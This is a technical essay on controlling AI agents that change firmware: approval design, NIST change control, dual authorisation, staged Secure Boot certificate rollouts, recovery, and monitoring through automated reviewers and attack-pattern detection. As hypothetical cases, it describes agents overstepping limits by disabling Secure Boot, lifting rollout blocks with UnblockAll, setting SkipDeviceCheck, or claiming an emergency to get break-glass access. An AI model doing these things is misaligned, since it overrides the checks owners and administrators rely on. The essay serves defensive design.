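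Some approvers can't judge a hardware setting, however clearly the screen presents it. A home user who is asked whether 1.35 volts is acceptable will click an answer without really reviewing the value. If nobody qualified is available, the agent should leave the setting unchanged and write out the question for a qualified person.

A home user may know things that no program can read from the machine. An approver might know that the payroll run is tonight, that the office will be empty until Monday, or that the laptop contains the only copy of a thesis. An approval request can include questions about facts like these.

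Before a BIOS update, the approval screen could ask the owner to find a copy of their BitLocker recovery key stored somewhere other than the encrypted disk, and to type the first eight characters of its identifier. The identifier is printed with the key but can't unlock the disk, so the owner can safely enter it, and a program can check that it matches. An owner who can't find the key learns this while the computer still works.

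Some faults are beyond any approver. Nobody could have spotted the one in HP's 2026 updates from the request alone.

### Change control in NIST SP 800-53

Organisations had rules for risky changes long before AI agents. The standard American reference is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems. Many private companies also use it.

CSF Tools' *CM-3* sets out the usual steps in change control. An organisation first determines which types of change need control. It then reviews each proposal for its effects on security and privacy, approves or rejects it, documents the decision, makes the approved change, keeps the records for a set time and monitors the whole process.

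An agent can do much of the paperwork, such as filling in the change request, listing the affected machines and drafting the recovery plan. But people have to decide beforehand which changes need control, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter that decision.

CM-5 limits who can make changes, and it explicitly covers firmware. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* explains that changes to hardware, software or firmware can significantly affect security, so only qualified and authorised individuals should have the access to start them. NIST wrote this with people in mind. The simplest way to apply it to an agent is to let the agent propose a change while a qualified person remains responsible for starting it.

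Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of KloudStax, recommends the same split in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that works on infrastructure can open a change and run the plan, but applying it requires a separate permission, and the change goes through the same review as one from a human engineer. An agent with a root shell has both permissions, so the split depends on removing the shell or having the firmware reject the change.

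#### Maintenance windows

Open Security Architecture, a site that reproduces the catalogue, lists change windows among CM-5's access restrictions. Change windows, also called maintenance windows, are the only times when people may make changes. For firmware, their main advantage is that someone can be on site to press a key or replace a board.

The maintenance window has to cover the restart as well as the firmware or settings write. Otherwise a BIOS setting that an agent queues at 03:55 could take effect at noon, when customers are using the server and the technician has gone home. The gateway between the agent and the servers should refuse any change that can't finish in time and cancel any still waiting when the window closes.

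### Two people for one change

Two of the dual-authorisation controls in SP 800-53 suit firmware changes. CM-5(4) covers changes to chosen parts of a system, and AC-3(2) covers privileged commands and other actions that the organisation selects. NIST includes neither in its standard sets of controls, even for high-impact systems, so each organisation has to decide where requiring a second person is justified.

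Under an older version of CM-5(4), reproduced by STIG Viewer, the two people involved in a change both need enough skill to determine whether it correctly carries out what was approved. A manager who signs whatever the engineer sends would not meet that standard.

Backup software is a good model. A company that loses its systems can recover from backups, so one careless administrator or stolen administrator account must not be able to delete them. SP 800-53 has a separate control, CP-9(7), that requires two people to delete backups.

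Veeam, a widely used backup program, calls its two-person approval rule four-eyes authorisation. When one administrator asks to delete backup files, the program holds the request until a second administrator approves it, and drops it if nobody answers in time. The rule also covers changes to user accounts. Otherwise, an administrator could create a second account and use it to approve their own request.

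Microsoft's Azure Backup goes further by giving a different person control of the second permission. That person, often on the security team, owns a separate object called a Resource Guard, which protects critical operations such as turning off the feature that keeps deleted backups for a while. The backup administrator needs temporary access from the owner for each job, so someone who takes over the administrator's account can't complete the operation alone.

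Firmware changes need the same three features: a request that expires, protection for the list of approvers, and a second permission that the first account can't grant itself. HPE's approval policies for server management can require two approvers, but an agent with the administrator role could delete those policies. Both approvers should also be people, because two agents running the same model are likely to make the same mistake.

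#### How much a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers who each catch half of the bad changes would together catch three quarters if their mistakes were independent. In practice, each reviewer is more likely to miss a change that the other has missed.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough comparison, because the automated reviewer judged the same commands as the testers. The reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those (5%). They stopped 137 (15%) of the 937 it caught. The testers were therefore less likely to stop a command that the reviewer had missed, which is when a second opinion matters most.

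An organisation can reduce this overlap by giving the two approvers different jobs. For a BIOS update on 2,000 servers, a hardware engineer could check the version against the server models, while the person who runs the service checks the timing and the recovery plan. Neither should see the other's answer before giving their own, because an approver who knows that a respected colleague has already agreed may sign off with little checking.

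A one-person business can't use dual authorisation. A waiting period is the nearest substitute, since the owner may see the request differently the next morning.

### Emergency access

Every approval rule needs an exception for nights and crises. If attackers are exploiting a firmware flaw and only one engineer is awake, waiting for a second approver could do more harm than installing a bad update.

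The usual solution is a "break-glass" account, which has more rights than normal and stays locked until needed. Using it alerts other people immediately, and the access ends after an hour or two. The next working day, a second person reviews everything that was done, and then someone changes the password. The agent should never be able to read that password or request the account itself, because an agent that treats a refusal as a problem to solve will tend to conclude that there is an emergency.

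An emergency should remove only the wait for the second approver, because a later review can catch misuse but can't repair a bricked server. The gateway still has to check the serial number, firmware version and exact setting, which takes less than a second. If people use emergency access every week, the normal process is probably too slow, and speeding it up will do more good than reprimanding them.

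### Whose name is in the log

After a failure, someone needs to find out which agent made the change, who asked for it and who approved it. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Giving the agent a separate account answers only the first question. Thakker told Help Net Security that when an agent does a task for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, so that the agent can do only what both it and that person are allowed to do, and the log shows both names.

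The log entry for a firmware change also needs to name the approver, who may not be the person the agent is working for. A useful entry might read: "Agent maint-3, working for R. Okafor, turned off virtualisation on serial number X4471. Approved by J. Moreno, approval 5512."

The gateway makes it harder to trace a change to its approver, because it logs in to every server with its own account. Thakker warns that a single shared login behind such a program makes all agents look identical in the logs. The server's log would show only the gateway, so the gateway has to record the approval number alongside the job number that the server returns. An investigator can then trace a broken server back to the person who approved the change.

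### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST is working on rules for agents' identities and permissions, but it hasn't finished any that an administrator could apply to firmware. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) started with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asked the public how to tie an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its actions, and how agents could keep tamper-proof logs that lead back to that approval. The paper contains many more questions than answers and never mentions firmware.

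NIST's post *Back to the Future* warns that relying too heavily on human approval causes "consent fatigue". It compares this to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. It also criticises running agents under a user's local account, because the agent can then impersonate the user and has all of the user's access. Most people who let an agent repair their own laptop run it this way.

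The second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the post's ten principles. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. People should become involved as the stakes rise, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST accepts that current technology can't meet all ten. It plans a practice guide with worked examples, but NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments.

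"SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The order also renamed NIST's other relevant project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. An overlay adapts the controls in SP 800-53 to one kind of system. NIST has proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents.

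As of 20 October 2026, NIST listed no draft of either agent overlay. Its most advanced overlay document was a January outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covers predictive AI. For now, administrators therefore have to work out for themselves how CM-3 and CM-5 apply to an agent, with help from the six-agency guidance of May 2026.

### Can an automated reviewer replace the person?

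The case for automated review of routine changes is strong. The automated reviewer in Anthropic's experiment blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and it did no worse in long sessions. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its employees, the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own approval mode and another model judged the harm.

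The automated reviewer did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the reviewer let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted a vague instruction as consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer could likewise treat an owner's instruction to "update everything" as permission for a BIOS update.

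These tests covered coding work, where most of the dangers are well known and appear in plain text. An automated reviewer would probably recognise a command that turns off Secure Boot. It would have no more information than a person about an undocumented controller command, and it can't detect that the office is empty until Monday. A single model reviewing changes to 2,000 servers could also make the same wrong decision on all of them.

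Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automated review for all of his coding but switches it off when the agent's work affects other teams.

With firmware too, an automated reviewer can replace the person for changes that software can undo and that can't stop the machine from starting. For anything more serious, it can review requests first and refuse bad ones, so the person has fewer to read. It shouldn't be able to approve these changes, and the person shouldn't see a green tick from it before deciding.

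An organisation can test its own reviewers by copying Anthropic's method. Once a week, the gateway could show the administrator a fake request with a serious fault, such as a BIOS file for the wrong model, and discard it whatever the answer. With five real requests each working day, this adds 4% to the workload.

If the administrator catches four of the first 20 fakes, the best estimate of the catch rate is 20%, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. Even that rough estimate is better than a guess when deciding which changes to send for review. Giving the same fakes to an automated reviewer would show whether it catches more than the administrator does on the organisation's own hardware.

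## Staged rollout, checking and recovery

Approvers miss many bad changes, and some faults show only when a machine restarts, so the remaining controls limit how many machines a bad change reaches and make more of the damage repairable. The best public example is Microsoft's replacement of the 2011 Secure Boot certificates, which changes firmware variables on PCs worldwide under a policy, without a person approving each machine.

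### Replacing the 2011 certificates

Windows PCs have carried the same Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot arrived. These certificates contain the public keys that the firmware trusts. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), the certificate for signing changes to the allow and deny lists expired on 24 June 2026. The certificate for other companies' boot loaders and add-in card firmware expired on 27 June, and the one for Windows' own boot loader (the boot manager) expired on 19 October.

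A PC with an expired Secure Boot certificate still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates, but it can't receive new protections for the early part of start-up (Microsoft, 2026). An administrator therefore has time to test. An agent told to get rid of the warning in Windows might turn off Secure Boot. Microsoft advises against this, and it would leave the PC less secure than the old certificates do.

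Windows replaces the certificates in five steps (Microsoft, 2026). At start-up and every 12 hours, a scheduled task reads a number called AvailableUpdates from the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. The number is a sum of flags, one for each remaining step, and Windows removes a flag when its step succeeds.

| Step | Change | AvailableUpdates afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0x5944 |
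| 1 | Add the new Windows certificate to the allow list | 0x5904 |
| 2 | Add the new certificate for add-in card firmware | 0x5104 |
| 3 | Add the new certificate for other companies' boot loaders | 0x4104 |
| 4 | Add a new Key Exchange Key, signed with the manufacturer's Platform Key | 0x4100 |
| 5 | Install a boot manager signed under the new Windows certificate | 0x4000 |

The 0x4000 flag, which remains set at the end, restricts steps 2 and 3 to PCs that already accepted the equivalent 2011 certificate. Without it, the update could allow a PC to start software that it wouldn't have started before.

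The new boot manager comes last because the firmware would reject it if the new certificate were missing from the allow list. The old certificate stays on the list, so a PC that stops halfway can still start with the old boot manager. If a step fails, the task logs an error and tries again at its next run. However, if the manufacturer never supplied the signed key for step 4, Windows goes on to step 5 without it.

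An agent with an administrator's account can start the whole process by writing 0x5944 to the registry and running the task. Neither command looks like a firmware change, so a rule that covers only flashing tools and direct writes to firmware variables would miss both. The rule should also name this registry value.

#### Revoking the old certificate

The firmware still accepts every old boot manager after the new certificates are added, including versions with a flaw that the BlackLotus malware uses to bypass Secure Boot. To block the flawed versions, an administrator can add the 2011 Windows certificate to the deny list.

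Secure Boot revocations are hard to undo. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) warns that nobody can reverse them while the PC continues to use Secure Boot, and that reformatting the disk does not remove them. Recovery drives with an old boot manager may no longer start the PC. If something goes wrong, someone has to open the BIOS menu, turn off Secure Boot, reset its keys to the factory values and repair the boot files before turning it back on.

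Microsoft has left this step optional and promises at least six months' notice before enforcing it. An agent would start it by writing 0x80 instead of 0x5944 to the same registry entry. An approval to "update the Secure Boot certificates" should therefore specify which value the agent may write.

### Grouping machines by evidence

Nobody could test every combination of PC model and firmware version in a laboratory, so Microsoft groups PCs with the same hardware and firmware into "buckets" and rates each bucket by how earlier updates went (*A Closer Look at the High Confidence Database*, 2026). The evidence comes from a controlled rollout to consumer PCs, according to a Microsoft engineer on Microsoft Tech Community. A bucket gets the top rating after enough successes and no failures, according to Microsoft's deployment guide for IT departments (2025).

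| Rating | What Microsoft knows | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High Confidence | Updates have succeeded on these PCs | Windows applies the certificates with a monthly update |
| Under Observation | Too little data so far | Windows may wait |
| No Data Observed | No PC of this kind appears in the data | The administrator has to test and plan |
| Temporarily Paused | A known fault affects these PCs | The PC waits for a fix, often new firmware |
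| Not Supported | The hardware or firmware can't take the automatic update | The administrator records an exception |

Each PC looks up its rating in a signed file that comes with Windows updates. Microsoft included the first high-confidence PCs in the update of 13 January 2026, according to its *Updates and announcements* (2026). According to *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* (2026), an article on the Czech news portal Centrum.cz, the September update was still adding more PCs, and Microsoft had not published how many remained.

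Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) reports that a BIOS update can reset a PC's rating to unrated. The reset is sensible because successes on one BIOS version are only weak evidence about the next. The same reasoning applies to an approval record that becomes void when the firmware version changes.

Most of the data comes from ordinary PCs, so the evidence is weakest for servers, whose failure would do the most damage. Microsoft tells server administrators to do extra testing.

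An organisation could apply the same test to an agent's standing approval for a BIOS version, and let the agent install it only after a set number of problem-free installations on that hardware model.

### What administrators decide

High-confidence PCs in an organisation get the certificates by default. Microsoft's list of registry settings includes one value that lets an administrator opt out and another that lets Microsoft manage the rollout. The second option requires sending diagnostic data. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) describes the automatic updates as "an assist, not a guarantee" and leaves IT administrators responsible for their whole fleet.

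For the remaining PCs, administrators choose the test machines, the order of the stages and when to stop. Microsoft's *Sample Secure Boot E2E Automation Guide* (2026) offers scripts that update one PC in each bucket, then two, four, eight and so on. The scripts block a bucket if PCs in it become unreachable. Treating unreachable PCs as failures is the right choice, because a bricked laptop can't report an error. A working laptop left in a drawer may also block its bucket, but that is tolerable.

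A rollout that starts with one machine and doubles the number changed each round takes 11 rounds to cover 2,000 identical machines. A fault that breaks every machine is apparent after the first round. If a fault breaks 2% of machines at random, there is about a 92% chance that at least one has failed by the end of the seventh round, when 127 machines have the change and 1,873 do not.

The scripts need an account with Domain Admin rights, which normally give control over every Windows machine in the organisation's network. An agent running the rollout under that account could lift every block with one documented option, UnblockAll. It would be safer to give the agent only the status report and have a person investigate and lift each block.

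### What went wrong

Some PCs can never finish the update because their manufacturers no longer support them and never signed the new Key Exchange Key. Windows cannot bypass the missing signature. These PCs keep working, but their protection gradually weakens.

Some faulty firmware did more harm by overwriting the allow list when Windows added a certificate, though it should have kept the existing entries. This removed the 2011 certificate while the PC's boot manager still depended on it, so the next restart failed. Microsoft's careful order of steps did not prevent this, because it relied on the firmware adding entries correctly.

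Comparing the whole allow list with a saved copy before the restart could have found this fault. Microsoft's published command for checking the list looks only for the new certificate, so it would return "True" even if every old entry were gone.

Other PCs required the BitLocker recovery key. Some required it once, because the firmware reported its new values one restart late. Others required it at every restart, because they were set to try starting from the network before their own disk. The network boot program was signed under the old certificate and the boot manager on the disk under the new one, so the measurements BitLocker checks never stabilised. Changing the boot order stopped the repeated recovery prompts.

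Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) reports that the administrator of more than 7,000 HP laptops saw recovery prompts in testing on machines that already had the latest BIOS. The administrator described the prompts at an online event in July, months after HP's faulty BIOS updates of April. On one model, the EliteBook 640 G10, going back to the previous version stopped the prompts but meant giving up the newer BIOS. The same article describes an ASRock desktop that gave a false warning about a changed processor at every restart until its owner replaced the motherboard.

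Microsoft paused the Secure Boot update for the affected groups of PCs because of known faults, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026). An agent may treat such a pause as an obstacle. Microsoft also blocks the separate revocation step on PCs with ARM processors because of faults in Qualcomm's firmware, and documents a registry value, SkipDeviceCheck, for ARM devices that don't use that firmware. An agent that set this value on a PC with Qualcomm's firmware would remove the block that protects the PC from those faults.

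#### A reset that repairs one fault and causes another

The firmware keeps two sets of Secure Boot variables. The active set determines which software may start, and the default set replaces it when someone resets Secure Boot. Windows changes only the active set, and changing the defaults requires new firmware from the manufacturer.

Suppose a PC has finished all five steps and months later someone resets Secure Boot to its defaults. If those defaults date from before the change, the reset removes the new certificate and the firmware blocks Windows. Someone then has to use another PC to make a recovery USB stick that restores the certificate.

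On a PC whose firmware overwrote the allow list, the same reset can fix the problem, because it restores the 2011 certificate that the old boot manager needs. The right action depends on which boot manager is on the disk and which certificates are in the defaults. A reset to factory settings is among the first steps on support pages, so an agent may well try it without checking either. The reset should require approval, and the approval request should include both facts.

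### How many machines to test

Suppose a share f of an organisation's machines would fail after a change, and an administrator tries it on k machines chosen at random. Each passes with probability 1 − f, so all of them pass with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

chance of revealing the fault = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| Machines tested | Fault affects 2% | Fault affects 10% | Fault affects 50% |
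|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 34% | 94% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 150 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Microsoft recommends testing four or more machines of each kind. Testing four is enough to catch a fault that affects most machines with a particular BIOS, as many firmware faults do. But it would usually miss a fault that stops one machine in 50 from starting, or 40 in a fleet of 2,000. Revoking the old certificate is harder to reverse and should therefore be tested on more machines, but Microsoft asks for only one test device of each class.

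Even if none of 50 test machines fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, or about 2% if none of 150 fails.

#### Why mixed models break the formula

The formula applies only if the test machines are a random sample of the fleet. Suppose 40 of an organisation's 2,000 laptops are an old model, and a BIOS setting breaks all 40 and no others. The fault affects 2% of the fleet, so 150 laptops chosen at random would very probably include an affected one. If the administrator instead tests 150 new laptops in the IT department, the chance of finding the fault is zero, whereas testing just one old laptop would reveal it.

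An administrator should therefore test every combination of model and BIOS version before adding more machines of the same kind. Settings can also affect the result. The PCs that tried to boot from the network first had nothing wrong with their hardware, and a test on identical PCs with a different boot order would have passed.

Faults that appear late also weaken a test. If only half of the failures appear during the test period, a test on 150 machines has about a 78% chance of revealing a fault that affects 2% of machines, down from 95%. No ordinary test would catch a reset that, six months later, stops a PC from starting.

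### Getting a machine back

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018) describe three functions. Protection limits firmware to authorised changes, detection finds corruption in code or critical settings, and recovery restores a sound version. Unlike NIST's earlier rules for the BIOS, the guidelines also cover firmware in parts such as embedded controllers, network cards and disks.

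A Surface laptop with working detection and recovery in its controller would probably have survived Copilot's scripts. At the restart, the controller would have detected that its stored firmware was corrupt and loaded a good copy. Detecting corruption is less useful against a faulty update from the manufacturer, because the code is authentic and intact, so the machine also needs a way to test whether the new firmware works.

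#### A second copy of the firmware

Some machines keep two copies of their firmware, so they can test an update without overwriting the working copy. The update goes into the unused copy. The machine starts from that copy once, and a program marks it as good after the operating system has loaded. If the copy isn't marked, the next restart uses the old one.

A machine that keeps two copies of its firmware can fall back on the old one only if that copy stays untouched until the new one has passed its checks. An agent that updates both copies in one session, perhaps to keep them consistent, leaves the machine with no old version to return to.

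Protection against downgrades can also make a backup copy unusable. Newer Windows boot managers contain a security version number and will not run if the firmware holds a higher one. After an administrator raises the number in the firmware, a saved copy of an older boot manager will not start.

#### Settings, keys and a separate way in

An administrator who has a saved copy of the old settings can undo one change without a factory reset. Owners are more likely to overlook the disk's recovery key. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 no longer triggers BitLocker recovery screen* (2026) reports that a clean installation of Windows 11 turns on BitLocker disk encryption automatically, so most users don't know they have it. The article also describes an ordinary Windows update in April 2026 after which some PCs with an unusual BitLocker policy required the key. It is therefore worth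 checking that the key is available before any change to the boot files, even if the BIOS stays the same.

An agent that needs to update both a server's BMC and its BIOS should finish and test one update before starting the other. If the BMC update fails, an administrator may still be able to reach the server through its operating system, just as the BMC provides access during a BIOS update. If both updates fail in the same session, the administrator could lose both routes.

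#### Restart before moving on

A machine should count as updated only after it has restarted, preferably twice. The first restart shows whether it starts, and the second shows whether a BitLocker prompt was a one-off or returns every time. The next step is to confirm the firmware version and settings, and that Secure Boot is on and disk encryption is active again. A program on another computer has to do this, because an agent on the machine itself may not start again.

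Testing 2,000 servers one after another at ten minutes each would take two weeks. If testing starts with one server, each round doubles the number tested in the previous round, and all the servers in a round restart together, the same tests take 11 rounds and less than two hours. An administrator then has time to wait a day between the early rounds, so that faults that are slow to appear can be found while few servers have the change.

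### What nobody can reverse

None of these methods can restore the keys in a cleared TPM, repair a processor destroyed by excess voltage, or recover the data on a locked disk without its recovery key. If the manufacturer blocks downgrades, the owner of a machine with a bad update has to wait for the next update.

Restoring a protection does not undo any harm done while it was off. An administrator can turn Secure Boot back on in a minute, but that does not recover data an intruder copied in the meantime or clean firmware the intruder altered. Staging limits these losses to a few machines, but it does not protect the machines in the first round.

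### Watching for harmful sequences

A test machine can pass every check while an agent slowly weakens it through changes that are each permitted. To help detect this kind of problem, Dell's business PCs have a feature called BIOS Events and Indicators of Attack, which monitors BIOS settings and reports suspicious changes in the Windows event log. A related Dell patent on detecting threats by monitoring chains of configuration changes describes the method, in which software records the chain of changes to BIOS or UEFI settings, compares it with stored patterns called indicators of attack, and raises an alert if they match.

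A pattern could cover the earlier example of an agent that suspends disk encryption, turns off Secure Boot and adds a boot entry, but it is difficult to choose the period to check. A one-day period would miss three changes spread over three weeks, while a one-year period would raise false alarms because an administrator may have good reasons to make all three changes in that time.

A monitor needs to check both the machine's current state and its history of changes. A state check can raise an alert whenever Secure Boot is off and disk encryption is suspended at the same time, however long ago each change took place. But it would miss an agent that unlocks a server's BMC, changes a setting and locks it again, because the lock looks normal afterwards and only the history shows that it was opened.

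Dell designed its indicators to detect intruders, and there seem to be no published figures for how many attacks or agent mistakes they catch. An organisation would have to write its own patterns for agents, starting with the shortcuts an agent takes when something blocks it. The alerts should also go to another computer immediately, because an administrator account can clear the Windows event log.

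An alert after a BIOS write may come too late to save the machine. If the gateway that sends an agent's changes also stores the patterns of harmful sequences, it can check each new request and the machine's history against them, and refuse a request that would complete such a sequence.
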